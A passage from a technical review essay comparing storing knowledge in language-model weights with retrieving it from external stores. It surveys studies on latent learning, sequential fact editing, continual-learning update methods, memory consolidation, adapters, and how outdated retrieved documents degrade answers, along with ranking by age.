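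Critics are surely right that a written description of a tumour's texture would be a poor substitute for experience. But a store can also hold the scans themselves, each with its diagnosis. A model that accepts images could then compare a new scan with the most similar old ones, without anyone having to describe the texture.

This works only if the retriever and the reader are already sensitive to the pattern. The retriever has to rank scans by the relevant texture rather than, say, the shape of the organ. The reader has to detect the difference from a handful of examples, whereas a radiologist learns to see it from many scans. If the model's weights don't represent the texture at all, adding scans to the store won't help.

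A store can also hold a model's internal states, which are lists of numbers rather than words. The nearest-neighbour language model described earlier does this, and its store of books closed much of the gap between a model trained on Wikipedia and one trained on books. Some of that improvement presumably came from style and rhythm, though the test did not isolate them. The remaining gap suggests that training on books taught the model something the store did not provide.

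Aubakirova and Bornstein themselves list stores of this kind among the modules that developers can attach to a model without retraining it. These modules include compressed key-value caches, which save the numbers a model computes while it reads a text, and adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. By their figures, a model with 8 billion weights and the right module can match a 109-billion-weight system on targeted tasks. An adapter that a system keeps on disk and loads when needed is both a stored entry and a set of weights, so the claim that tacit knowledge can live "only in the weights" is hard to use against stores in general. It is still a fair objection to stores of text, though the article gives only examples to support it, not an experiment.

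### What training misses and retrieval can recover

The objections so far assume that training gives a model more flexible knowledge than a store can. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, found cases where the reverse is true. (The lead author also wrote the essay on the problems of continual learning discussed earlier.)

The term "latent learning" comes from experiments with rats in the 1920s. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water in it. When the experimenters put them back hungry or thirsty, the rats rushed to the right places. They had learned where the food and water were before they had any use for the information. Lampinen and colleagues argue that neural networks are bad at this. Training teaches a network what its current task requires, in the form the task presents it, and the network may be unable to use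 the same information for a different task later.

Reversed relations are the simplest example. A model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" can answer "Who did Plato teach?" but often fails on "Who taught Aristotle?" It answers the second question easily when the original sentence is in the prompt.

To study this, they trained small networks from scratch on four kinds of task:

- **Reversals.** The networks saw 20,000 facts about 1,000 invented entities, and the reversed versions of all but 200 of them. The test asked for the missing 200.
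- **Codebooks.** Each of 4,096 codes replaced 40 input symbols with others. In some codes, certain symbols appeared in the definition but never in a message that the network practised encoding. The test was to encode messages made up only of those symbols, without the definition in view.
- **Categories.** The networks read 11,000 short documents about a hierarchy of things and their properties. Multiple-choice questions with 64 options then tested reversals and simple logical inferences.
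- **Mazes.** An agent learned to find 15 of the 20 objects in each maze. The test was to find the other five, which it had often passed on the way to something else.

They compared ordinary networks with networks that could also retrieve past episodes. The retrieval came from an "oracle", meaning the experimenters always supplied at least one useful episode. In most tasks they also added irrelevant ones, for a total of three to seven.

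On reversals and codebooks, the ordinary networks scored close to zero on the crucial test. They could recite a code's definition from memory, and they could encode the same symbols when the definition was in the prompt, but they couldn't combine the two abilities. With retrieval, the networks did very well on both tests. Neither training on much larger batches nor retrieving irrelevant episodes produced the same gain.

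The benefit was smaller elsewhere. On the category questions, both kinds of network did fairly well when they could guess from associations (an eagle is a bird, so it probably has wings). When those clues were reduced, retrieval helped modestly. It clearly helped in the mazes, though agents remained much worse at finding the five untrained objects than the other 15. In one version of the mazes, the agent saw pixels and retrieved saved internal states instead of text. Retrieval still helped, even though the agent's weights had changed since it saved those states. This modestly supports storing information that nobody has put into words.

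These results complicate the compression argument. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the compression in training ties knowledge to the task and format in which the network learned it. A verbatim record keeps details that had no use at the time, so a reader can later use them in ways nobody foresaw.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the two concern different kinds of generalisation. Xu and colleagues consider a rule that a learner can extract from many examples, and Lampinen and colleagues agree that weight training is good at learning such rules. In their experiments, it does badly when a task requires a specific fact from a single earlier experience with a different task. Xu and colleagues read the oracle results as a case where ᾱ is close to 1, since good retrieval brings out abilities that the weights already contain.

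Better training can also solve some of these problems. For example, a developer can add the reversed version of each fact to the training data. But the developer then has to guess in advance which questions will matter, and a store can make that guess unnecessary.

A network needs some training before it can use what it retrieves. When the researchers removed the documents in which a fact and its reversal appeared together, the network with retrieval scored only about 12% on the reversal test, and its counterpart in a similar experiment with codebooks scored about 6%. Although both networks had practised with retrieved episodes throughout, they apparently first had to learn, within single documents, how to use one piece of text to complete another. An external store may therefore be of little use to a model whose weights lack this skill.

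The experiments also set aside the problem of finding the right episode, as Lampinen and colleagues point out. In the text version of the mazes, they found that the oracle had to supply a past run through the same maze that included the target object and started at or near the agent's current position. An ordinary retriever has to find the right episode without an oracle, and latent information is especially hard to search for because the episode that contains it was about something else. Suppose a report on repairing the press mentions in passing that the pump room floods every spring. If someone later asks where to keep the spare motors, a search for text about storing motors is unlikely to find that report, even though it would settle the question.

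## Knowledge in the weights, in the context, or in both: the experiments

Three studies from 2026 test where a model's new knowledge should go. One writes facts into a model's weights one at a time, another compares eight ways of updating the same model, and a third gives a robot's past experience to a model either through training or in its prompt. None of them compares weight updates with retrieval from a store that grows during the test, which is roughly the comparison Xu, Dai and Zhang asked for.

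### Twenty facts, one after another

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, trained Qwen3-4B on twenty invented facts in sequence. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact they trained a new LoRA adapter and merged it into the weights, so every update started from weights that all the earlier updates had changed.

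The study compared two kinds of training text. One repeated the same statement of a fact in two fixed formats. The other used 24 varied examples: rewordings of the fact, questions and answers about it, consequences drawn from it, and contrasts between it and common knowledge.

The test questions were new to the model, and some required it to use the fact, for example to decide whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Strict grading accepts only the conclusion that the vessel would melt. Lenient grading also accepts an answer that just says Zorvathine melts below −10 °C. The gap between the two scores measures how often the model can recite a fact but not use it. Right after a single update, the gap was 26 to 28 points with repeated statements and 3 to 4 points with varied examples. Training on the repeated sentence for eight times as long did not consistently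 improve performance on questions that required using the fact.

After the twentieth update, strict accuracy on the first nineteen facts was 1% when the model was trained on repeated statements and 46% when it was trained on varied examples. On a second set of invented facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%. Varied examples helped a lot, but even with them the model got more than half of the questions wrong after only twenty facts.

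O'Neill and colleagues also tried distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher model's probabilities for each next word. Here the teacher was the same model with the fact in its prompt, so the method tries to move knowledge from the prompt into the weights. The mismatch between teacher and student can be measured in two directions:

forward = Σ p(w) × log [p(w) / q(w)]

reverse = Σ q(w) × log [q(w) / p(w)]

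where p(w) and q(w) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to word w. The forward measure mainly penalises a student that misses words the teacher finds likely. The reverse measure mainly penalises one that favours words the teacher finds unlikely.

When the student trained on answers the teacher had written, accuracy on the earlier facts was 13% at the end of the sequence. When the student wrote the answers and the teacher supplied probabilities for each next word, accuracy was 27% with the forward measure and 31% with the reverse one. All three are below the 46% from ordinary training on the varied examples. One possible reason is that the teacher was the current model, so any damage from earlier updates also affected the answers and probabilities it supplied.

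### Why the earlier facts disappear

A separate experiment tested whether a model's retention of a fact depends on how it was trained on that fact or on the training that follows. The researchers trained the model on a starting fact and then on ten others, varying the training text for both the starting fact and the later ones. They used 24 starting facts, with three runs of each. The table gives strict accuracy on the starting fact after all the training.

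| Training text for the starting fact | Later facts: repeated statements | Later facts: varied examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Using varied examples to teach the later facts raised retention of the starting fact by an average of 37.6 points (95% confidence interval 28.9 to 46.3). Using them for the starting fact itself made no clear difference. So a developer can't protect a fact by teaching it well, because whether the model retains it depends on how every later update is done. An append-only store avoids this problem because new entries leave earlier ones unchanged, although they can still rank above them in retrieval.

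Variety itself may not be what protects the earlier facts. Training on one repeated sentence moves the weights further than the same number of steps on varied examples, and larger movements tend to cause more forgetting. O'Neill and colleagues did not control for this difference. They tried a penalty on overlap between successive adapters, which made the updates more separate but did not clearly improve retention.

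Some of the forgotten facts left traces. In 54 cases, a model trained on repeated statements answered every question about an earlier fact wrongly. Yet the log-probability it gave to a sentence stating the fact kept a median of 69% of its original increase. About 69% of the wrong answers contained material from a fact learned later. Later training seems to have redirected the answers more than it erased the facts. The evidence is indirect, because it rests on the probability of one sentence per fact, and nobody showed that the model could recover the right answers.

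Twenty updates with varied examples also lowered accuracy on 100 unrelated test items, mostly mathematics and general knowledge, from 81.0% to 62.3%.

### The same facts in the prompt

With the relevant fact in its prompt, the original model scored 91% under lenient grading, compared with 4% without it. The 91% is not directly comparable to the 46% for varied training, which was graded strictly. The prompt also always contained the right fact and no distractors, so the test assumes perfect retrieval.

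A fairer comparison uses strict scores on questions that require applying a fact or combining it with other knowledge. After twenty updates with varied examples, the model scored 45.6% on these questions from its weights alone (across nineteen facts) and 77.4% with the matching fact back in the prompt (across all twenty). Perfect retrieval therefore leads by about 32 points, and a real retriever would lose some of that lead. Twenty short facts on different subjects would be easy to search, but a retriever might lose much more with a million similar entries.

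The updates also made the model worse at using text in its prompt. On questions about facts that were never part of its training, with each fact supplied in the prompt, it scored 83.3% before any updates and 73.9% after twenty varied updates. Combining retrieval with frequent weight updates may therefore weaken the model's ability to use the text it retrieves.

### Eight update methods in a changing world

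Unlike invented facts, real facts change. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tests eight update methods on several kinds of change, mostly with Qwen3-8B. Two methods, GEPA and ACE, change only the text in the prompt. GEPA has a language model reflect on failures and propose new instructions, then keeps the versions that score best. ACE maintains the playbook of notes described earlier. Four other methods train the weights, two of them by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Of the remaining two, one compresses material into a small learned component and the other makes temporary changes to the weights.

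None of the eight is a retrieval system. Even ACE puts its whole growing playbook into the prompt, so it never has to find the right entry. The results therefore can't show whether RAG would have done better or worse than weight training.

For the most relevant test, Harrington and colleagues collected facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. At each of three stages, they gave a method 500 changed facts, then tested it on 50 changed facts and 50 unchanged ones. They reported the share of hits, meaning answers with an F1 score of at least 0.5 out of 1 against the correct answer.

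GEPA did best on the changed facts, reaching 0.24 at the last stage, but its score on the unchanged facts fell from 0.32 after the first stage to 0.26 after the third. GEPA doesn't change the weights, so the drop probably happened because the new instructions changed how the model answered questions it could previously get right. The optimisation rewarded only performance on the changed facts, so it did not penalise this drop. The same thing could happen in any system that puts a lot of new text into every prompt.

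These numbers are fragile, however, because a fall of 0.06 on 50 questions is only three questions. Harrington and colleagues also ran a cleaned version of the test, which leaves out edits that only affect formatting and gives partial credit for partly correct answers. In this version, the trade-off between changed and unchanged facts disappeared, and most methods did no better on the changed facts than the original model. Only the two reinforcement learning methods gained, reaching about 0.22 at the last stage, compared with 0.17 for the original model. The researchers did not include the obvious baseline of searching the newest version of Wikipedia, which should contain most of the answers to both kinds of question.

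In another test, the model read a company's annual filing and predicted whether its share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. The methods learned from filings for 2015 to 2020, one year at a time. The original model was right about half the time, no better than guessing. SDFT, which trains a model on new material while keeping it close to its own earlier predictions, rose to about 62% on years it had not yet seen. GEPA and ACE got worse on future years, and GEPA's new instructions were mostly generic advice about reading financial reports. I would not put much weight on the ranking, because the test included only 50 filings per year. When one future year remains, an accuracy of 62% has a standard error of about 7 points.

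Text notes did better in a web test, where an agent worked through chains of dependent steps in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. On three-step chains, an ACE playbook raised the success rate of a 32-billion-weight Qwen model from 32.4% to 46.5%. Further training raised Qwen3-8B from zero to 40.0%. The two gains aren't comparable, because the smaller model learned from a larger model's successful attempts, while the playbook came from the agent's own. The playbook also had no separate test set, so part of its gain may come from practice on the same chains. Success fell as the chains grew, and the further-trained model completed only 6.7% of the ten-step chains.

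### A robot arm and its memories

*Externalise the Memory* (Tu, 2026) comes closest to comparing the same experience in weights and in context. In a simulator, a model that accepts images has to guide a robot arm to within 5 cm of a cube. After each attempt, the model writes a short lesson. At the start of a new attempt, the system retrieves lessons from similar situations, each with the outcome and first camera image of the attempt it came from.

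Tu used a model with this memory as a teacher and trained four adapters on its behaviour. All four learned from the same attempts. Their training text always included the teacher's actions, and for some adapters it also included the teacher's reasoning, a summary of the retrieved lessons, or both. Tu then tested each adapter on 100 attempts without retrieval and 100 with retrieval from the teacher's 547 stored lessons.

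| What the adapter learned from | Successes without retrieval | Successes with retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No adapter | 22 (in a separate run) | 48 |
| Actions | 25 | 53 |
| Reasoning and actions | 15 | 49 |
| Lessons and actions | 19 | 55 |
| Lessons, reasoning and actions | 26 | 53 |

Tu registered the main hypotheses and tests in advance, which makes it harder to pick a favourable comparison afterwards. The registered test of retrieval against training compares the 49 successes in the third row with the 26 in the last row, a difference of 23 points. These two systems differ in their adapters as well as in their access to the store. Comparing the same adapter with and without retrieval better isolates the effect of retrieval, and gives 49 successes against 15, a difference of 34 points. Tu did not register this comparison as a main test and labels it exploratory, but the difference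 is far too large to plausibly be due to chance.

Another registered test compared training on lessons, reasoning and actions with training on actions alone. The scores were 26 and 25, so including the lessons in the training text had no detectable benefit. But with 100 attempts each, a difference had to be about 14 points to be significant, more than the 10 points Tu had set out to detect. Tu therefore withdrew the claim that the memory had moved into the weights, but did not conclude that it couldn't.

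The remaining figures in the right-hand column come from tests that Tu added later and registered before running. They show that the benefit doesn't depend on any particular adapter. Contrary to Tu's prediction, the model with no adapter did about as well as the others once it had the lessons.

The arm's first moves suggest an explanation. All four adapters had learned roughly the same average correction to the arm's usual error and applied it in most situations. With retrieval, the corrections varied more from one attempt to the next. Tu concludes that weights readily learn a correction that is right on average, but a correction that depends on the situation belongs in the context. Tu also cites a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, in which lessons worked better in the weights, and suggests this may be because those lessons were general rules.

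The two routes carried slightly different information because retrieval supplied images and the training text contained only summaries. The store was also frozen, so the experiment tests the use of past experience but not its accumulation. On a harder task with only 100 stored attempts, successes rose from 14 to 20 out of 100 with retrieval, which is not a statistically significant difference. A larger store might have helped more, but the tasks differ in too many ways to tell.

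### Store first, train later

*Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that uses both routes. A core model supplies general abilities, a working memory holds what the model needs for the current task, and a long-term memory keeps facts and experiences between tasks.

While the agent is working, it retrieves entries from long-term memory and saves new ones, which lets it adapt at once. Occasionally, when idle, the system replays its stored experience and trains the core model on it, a process called consolidation. It can then compress or delete entries that the core model has absorbed. In the maintenance example, the assistant could look up a new pump's manual on the day it arrives. Months later, training on many repair reports might make it better at diagnosing pumps in general, and the part numbers could stay in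 the store.

The case for the design rests on how different kinds of memory behave. Dorovatas and colleagues compare them roughly as follows:

| | Raw records | Stored embeddings | A trained network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capacity | Grows without limit | Grows without limit | Limited by the network's size |
| Risk that new items disturb old ones | Low | Low | High |
| Removing one item | Easy | Easy | Difficult |
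| Cost of finding an item | Grows with the store | Grows with the store | Depends on the network's size |
| Help with new cases | Limited | Some | Strong |

They argue that retrieval alone isn't enough, because long prompts are expensive and can make answers worse, and a frozen model can't adapt to fundamental changes in its task. They also object that RAG has no mechanism for selective forgetting. This objection seems weaker, judging by their own table, because removing a record is easy once something decides which one to remove. They argue against relying on weight updates alone because updates are expensive, each one needs careful tuning, and they can make the model forget what it learned before.

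The paper contains no experiments, so its central claim remains a hypothesis. Training the core model only rarely should limit the damage, but that depends on how much harm each round does. None of these studies tested whether one large update from a thousand entries is safer than a thousand small ones. The twenty-fact experiment is a reason for caution, because its updates damaged the model's general ability and its use of the prompt. Replaying older material might help, since it prevented forgetting in some of Marek and colleagues' experiments. Tu's results also suggest that consolidation could preserve the average lesson but lose the details the agent needs to judge when to apply it. If the system then deleted the original records, it could not recover those details.

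### Training weights on what retrieval supplies

Other systems use retrieval mainly during training and answer without a search. One is the hybrid from *From Lookups to Lessons*, whose separate module learns to reproduce the effect of retrieved text. The module adds about 1.5 billion weights to Mistral-7B, and its training passages come from a keyword search of Wikipedia. When the system answers a question, it computes

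final scores = model's scores + γ × module's correction

for every possible next word, and then turns the scores into probabilities. Setting γ to 0 gives the original model back. If the model already predicts the right word without the passages, the module has little to learn, which should keep it from interfering with answers that were correct.

Across five sets of questions, the average F1 score rose from 32.8 to 34.5. The gain is small because, on 38,627 questions, the module corrected 704 wrong answers but made 381 right ones wrong.

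Comparing the module with live retrieval does not show how much knowledge the transfer lost. On the three open-domain question sets, live keyword search lowered F1 from 38.5 to 31.9, so the module easily beat it. On HotpotQA, live search and the module produced almost identical gains of 2.8 points. A stronger retriever would be a harder test. Another practical drawback of the transfer is that the developer has to retrain the module to include new documents.

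Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Decoder at Scale*, used the nearest-neighbour language model as the teacher instead. They built a store of 207 billion contexts, saved the nearest-neighbour predictions, and trained separate memory models to imitate those predictions. Each memory model runs alongside a frozen language model, and the system blends their probabilities as the original nearest-neighbour system did.

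A memory model with 6.9 billion weights raised the average score of Pythia-410M, a small language model, from 29.9 to 37.3 over 17 tests. Pythia-12B, which has more weights than the smaller model and its memory combined, scored 37.2 without a memory model.

This is a good result, but the memory model is itself a large language model. It started as Pythia-6.9B and trained on another 300 billion tokens, so the system received training that Pythia-12B did not. The store also came from the Pile, the text collection on which the Pythia models had already trained. The experiment therefore shows that a separate memory can be an efficient use of weights, but it doesn't show a model learning new facts over time. The work on specialised subjects comes closer to showing this. Memory models with 1.7 billion weights, trained on biology, law or finance, raised the average score across the three subjects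 by more than 9 points for Qwen3 models of every size tested.

Xu, Pang and colleagues (2026) ran a direct test with new facts in *RING* (this is a different Xu from the critic of retrieval). They tried to put about 170,000 news articles from June and July 2025 into the weights of Qwen3 models that had been trained before then. RING copies the part of each layer thought to hold factual knowledge. The original stays fixed, the copy is trained on the news, and a small network called a router chooses between them for each token.

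Training has three stages:

1. The copy learns the articles, while everything else stays fixed.
2. The model learns to answer a question by first writing out the relevant passage from memory and then giving the answer.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards it for recalling the right passage and for answering correctly.

The last stage raised accuracy on the English questions from 28.4% to 35.1%, so without it the model had evidently stored facts that it could not retrieve. RING therefore also has a retrieval problem, inside the weights. The table compares its accuracy with that of the best system that searched the articles.

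| Model and language | Best search system | RING |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 billion weights, English | 39.5% | 35.1% |
| 8 billion weights, Chinese | 41.1% | 32.4% |
| 14 billion weights, English | 38.3% | 41.2% |
| 14 billion weights, Chinese | 39.8% | 37.9% |

Search beat RING in three of the four comparisons. The search system did slightly worse with the larger model in both languages, which is odd, because a stronger model should make better use of the same passages. RING's one win may therefore be partly due to a weak search set-up.

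With the smaller model, RING produces its first token after 0.40 seconds, compared with 4.05 seconds for the best search system. However, RING writes out the recalled passage, typically about 200 tokens, before it begins the answer, so the time saved in waiting for an answer must be less than the difference between these figures.

Xu and colleagues also fed the articles to the model in batches, from 20,000 to 100,000, without repeating old ones. Accuracy fell from about 27% to about 12% with ordinary further training, but stayed above 30% with RING. This is much better evidence for learning in the weights than the twenty-fact experiment, which used simpler methods and a smaller model. It is also the closest any of these systems comes to a growing body of knowledge.

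But moving the articles into the weights loses much of a store's convenience. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that RING needs more training whenever the facts change, and consider it less suitable for fast-moving subjects. The recalled passage may differ from the original article, so a user can't treat it as a quotation or easily trace its source. Removing a particular article, such as one that contains private information, is also harder.

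### Choosing among stored adapters

A developer can avoid some of these problems by keeping the weights for each subject in a separate adapter. The system can add or delete one subject at a time, as it can with text, but it has to load the right adapter for each question. *A Storage-Retrieval Gap in Parametric Knowledge Graph Memory* (Pulici, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with 150 films. For each film, the researchers trained an adapter for a small Qwen model on facts such as the director and release year, then asked new questions without supplying any text.

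In a test on 30 of the films, the model scored 1.7% without an adapter and 30.0% with the adapter for the film in question. An adapter for the wrong film left the score at 1.7%, so the gain came from facts about the film and not from general practice at answering. Still, 30% is low, given that a short passage about the film would answer the questions.

Pulici and colleagues then removed each film's own adapter and let the system choose another by similarity. One method compared the question's embedding with those of the films' facts, and another compared the adapters' weights. Neither improved the score. The embedding search found related films, such as another by the same director, but one film's adapter doesn't contain another film's release year.

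This would be an unfair test of ordinary search, because no other adapter could be expected to hold the answer. Pulici and colleagues point out that matching the film's title would often have found the right adapter if it had been available. The experiment does show that retrieving a similar but wrong adapter helps very little. Unlike an adapter, a text passage can be inspected, so a reader can see that it is about the wrong film or find a useful detail in it.

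Choosing the right adapter also gets harder as the number of adapters grows. In their news test, Xu and colleagues included a system called LAG, with one adapter per article and a rule for selecting adapters for each token. With the smaller model, LAG answered 24.5% of the English questions correctly, compared with 26.9% for ordinary further training on all the articles. They attribute the lower score to wrong selections, since LAG was designed for around a thousand adapters and this test used 170,000.

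Multi-hop questions are even harder. To find out which of two films came out first, the system would have to load both adapters and combine their weights without damaging either set of facts. With two text passages, it could put both in the prompt.

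## Staleness: when stored knowledge goes out of date

A passage of text is much easier to replace than a fact in a model's weights, but a person or program still has to replace it when the facts change. Otherwise it becomes stale, meaning that it was once correct but no longer is. Staleness takes four forms, and the problem can lie in the documents, the system that searches them, or the model that reads them.

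| What is out of date | Invented example |
| --- | --- |
| A document | The only passage about a company names Alice as its chief executive, but Bo now has the job. |
| One of two versions | The store holds the passage about Alice and a newer one about Bo. |
| The retriever or its index | The company has renamed its main product, and an encoder trained before the change does not place the two names close together. |
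| The reader | The model learned about Alice in training and answers without searching. |

An operator who updates every document fixes the first problem but not the last, because the reader may never look.

### Why adding a fact does not remove the old one

Adding new entries to a store leaves old ones intact, which protects it from catastrophic forgetting but also means that outdated facts can still be retrieved. Suppose someone asks who runs a company, and the store holds a three-year-old passage naming Alice and a six-month-old passage naming Bo. If their similarities to the question are 0.82 and 0.79, plain retrieval ranks Alice's passage first, because cosine similarity takes no account of age. If the system passes on only the top passage, the language model sees only Alice's name, and if it passes on both, the model has to choose between them. The system can therefore give the wrong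 answer even though the store contains the right one.

Better embeddings may not help much, because the old and new versions of a fact often differ by a single word or number. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy amended from 30 days to 60. Both versions are almost equally similar to a question about the policy.

Some collections go stale slowly. *Still Fresh?* (2026) checked whether the 2025 files of LangChain, a software library, still contained the facts needed to answer questions that programmers had asked about it in 2023 and 2024. The files still supported all but one of those facts. But each collection in the study was a snapshot of the files at one time. A store that accumulated snapshots would also have to resolve any conflicts between them.

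### What outdated passages do to answers

The first benchmarks in this area mostly tested whether a system could keep up with new facts. StreamingQA (2022) attached dates to its questions, TemporalWiki (2022) generated tests from successive snapshots of Wikipedia, and FreshQA relied on people to recheck the answers to 600 questions. None of them labelled the outdated passages, so they couldn't measure the harm those passages do.

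In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for this purpose. They compared monthly Wikipedia snapshots from June to November 2024, extracted the facts that had changed, and wrote 96,124 questions, each with a current and an outdated answer. Unlike in the Wikipedia-change experiment of Harrington and colleagues, the system being tested can search, and the collection it searches holds old and new versions of every article.

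A correct answer scores 1, an admission of ignorance 0 and a wrong answer −1, and the average is given as a percentage. Llama 3.1 70B scored 88.7 when it received the right passage with two distractors, and 88.0 with six. But it scored only 73.0 with the right passage and one outdated passage, and 63.9 when five distractors were added. An outdated passage is more harmful than an ordinary distractor because it answers the question in the expected form. Models also scored lower with only an outdated passage than with neither version, because with neither they usually admitted that they didn't know.

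The prompts included the current date, the date each document was last modified, and an instruction to prefer the newest information. The models didn't follow this instruction reliably, and their scores depended heavily on the order of the passages. With one current and one outdated passage, Llama 70B scored 83.9 when the current one came first and 61.0 when it came last. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 7.8 when the current one came first and 61.5 when it came last, so no single ordering rule would have suited both models.

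These are 2024 models, and the test is harsh in that the outdated passages are earlier versions of the same articles and closely resemble the current ones. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested newer models on 317 official recommendations and rules that had since been reversed, in medicine, law, software and platform policy. One is the routine use of beta-blockers after certain heart attacks. They counted only questions that a model answered correctly without retrieval, then gave it one outdated document and no current one. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers.

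Across four open models and the four subjects, the share of correct answers lost ranged from 17% to 91%. But those prompts told the model to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge, so the rates partly reflect instruction-following. With a neutral prompt on the medical questions, Llama 3.1 8B lost 30% of its correct answers and Qwen 2.5 7B lost 37%. These are better estimates of the effect of an outdated document alone, though many real products do tell the model to rely on the retrieved text.

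### Retrieved text against the reader's own belief

A model's belief is the answer it gives without retrieved text. Whether the model keeps that answer when a document contradicts it affects the case for a growing store. New entries don't help a model that always keeps its own answer, but a model that always adopts the document's answer can be wrong when the entry is out of date.

Current models mostly defer to the text in their prompt, even when it is false. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put a false sentence before each of 450 simple factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. The rate fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5 when they first answered from their weights and then saw the false sentence presented as a new source. After answering, models also kept facts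 about popular subjects more often than facts about obscure ones. Telling models to use their own knowledge lowered the rate much further, to between 6% and 71% across five models.

Unlike the false sentences in that experiment, real updates are true and often plausible. Ahmed and colleagues also tested real updates. When they replaced the outdated medical document with the current one, again with an instruction to follow the document, six open models corrected 97% to 100% of the answers they had got wrong. So a good new entry usually corrects the model's answer once the model is shown it. The much lower deference to outdated documents under neutral prompts may be due to the smaller models, the subject matter, or the year printed on each document, which could have made the text easier to discount.

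Two earlier benchmarks, DynamicQA and MULAN, gave opposite results on whether facts that change are harder to override than facts that don't. In *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*, Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026) ran each benchmark's method on the other's data. MULAN's finding that changing facts are easier to update held under both methods, while DynamicQA's data gave mixed results. DynamicQA had classified facts as changeable by their number of Wikipedia edits, which misclassified some permanent facts, such as who directed a film. MULAN's result therefore looks more credible, at least for the small models tested.

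Sometimes the weights contain the new fact as well as the old one. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights on changes of office-holder, such as a new head of state or head coach. In 4% to 10% of the cases where a model could produce the newer name when the question included a date, it preferred the older name without the date and the newer one with it. A prefix giving the date recovered the newer name in 61% to 81% of these conflicts. So retrieval isn't always necessary, but the operator has no reliable way to detect these cases, since automatic detectors did little better than chance.

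What a model learned in training matters most when the model itself decides whether to search. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) gave eight frontier models web search and asked about people who had died or left office after the models' training data ended. For example, the computer scientist Tony Hoare died in March 2026. A direct question asks whether he is alive. An indirect question asks for veteran British computer scientists who could write the foreword to a book, and an answer that includes Hoare is wrong.

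At high effort, nearly every model answered at least 96.5% of direct questions about deaths correctly. On indirect questions about deaths, the median drop in accuracy was 27.5 points at high effort and 40.5 at low effort. The drops were smaller for people who had left office, at 15.0 and 18.7 points, perhaps because models treat office-holding as temporary. Most failures on deaths happened because the model never checked, and in one set-up Claude Opus 4.7 ran no searches on 23% of those questions, even at high effort.

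Phukan and colleagues kept only requests for which the model named the person every time without search, so ordinary requests would produce fewer such errors. Still, the finding counts against treating a store as an update to the model, because adding the news of a death changes the answers only to questions that prompt a search for it.

### Ranking by age

The simplest remedy for competing versions is to lower a passage's score as it gets older:

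adjusted score = similarity × 2^(−age / half-life)

The half-life is the time the score takes to fall by half. With a half-life of two years, the passages about the company swap ranks. The last row adds a passage that answers a different question, about where Alice was born.

| Passage | Age in years | Similarity to its question | Age factor | Adjusted score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alice is chief executive | 3 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
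| Bo is chief executive | 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Alice's birthplace | 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Bo now ranks well ahead. But the passage about the birthplace is still true, and almost any recent passage that mentions Alice will outrank it. A longer half-life would help the birthplace passage keep its rank, but it would do the same for outdated job titles, so one decay rate can't suit all facts.

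Adding the age term instead of multiplying by it softens the penalty. Grofsky (2025), in *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG*, uses

score = α × similarity + (1 − α) × 2^(−age / half-life)

with α set to 0.7 by default. The birthplace passage would then score 0.64. Even so, a passage written today with a similarity of only 0.50 would score 0.65 and outrank it.

Grofsky tested the formula on descriptions of software vulnerabilities. It put the newest relevant item in the top ten 60% of the time, while plain similarity never did. On a collection of login records, the formula went from complete failure to complete success when Grofsky tuned the weight to that collection. An operator who copies the default settings may therefore gain nothing. Existing products use such defaults. According to *Time-Decayed Vector Search in the Rhythm of TANGO* (2026), OpenClaw,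 an open-source agent, has a half-life of 30 days. In the multiplying version of the formula, that half-life would leave a year-old note with about 0.02% of its original score.

Ouyang and colleagues tested decay on their Wikipedia collection. Without it, the top five results included an outdated document for 88% of questions and a current one for 87%. A decay function reduced the outdated share to 50%, but it also reduced the current share to 70%, because it pushed some old but still current documents out of the top five.

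Wikipedia's revision history gives a rough idea of how much the decay rates need to differ. Karhade (2026), in *Not All Memories Age the Same*, tracked 107 articles through their revisions. Opening sentences lasted a median of 43 days before editors noticeably changed them, while entries in the summary boxes lasted about ten years. Editors may rewrite an opening sentence that is still true, so these figures, which measure edits, exaggerate how fast knowledge expires, but their ordering is believable.

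Karhade also found that the shape of the curve is wrong. In a half-life model, an entry's chance of becoming outdated next month is the same however long it has lasted. Karhade fits a more flexible curve for the probability that an entry is still current at age t:

S(t) = exp(−(t / τ)^κ)

Here τ sets the timescale. If κ is 1, this is ordinary half-life decay. If κ is below 1, the longer an entry has lasted, the less likely it is to change soon. Karhade found values below 1 for every group of Wikipedia entries in which changes occurred and for nine of ten groups in simulated medical records. Mixing fast-changing and slow-changing facts in one group can produce the same pattern, so individual facts may not behave this way. The two explanations have similar implications for ranking, because an entry that has survived for decades is probably a durable one.

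Karhade's method, which learns a separate decay rate for each type of fact, setting and individual, was not clearly better than ignoring age. On a synthetic collection, it scored 0.260 on a ranking measure that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.274 when age was ignored. A single decay rate scored much lower, at 0.015.

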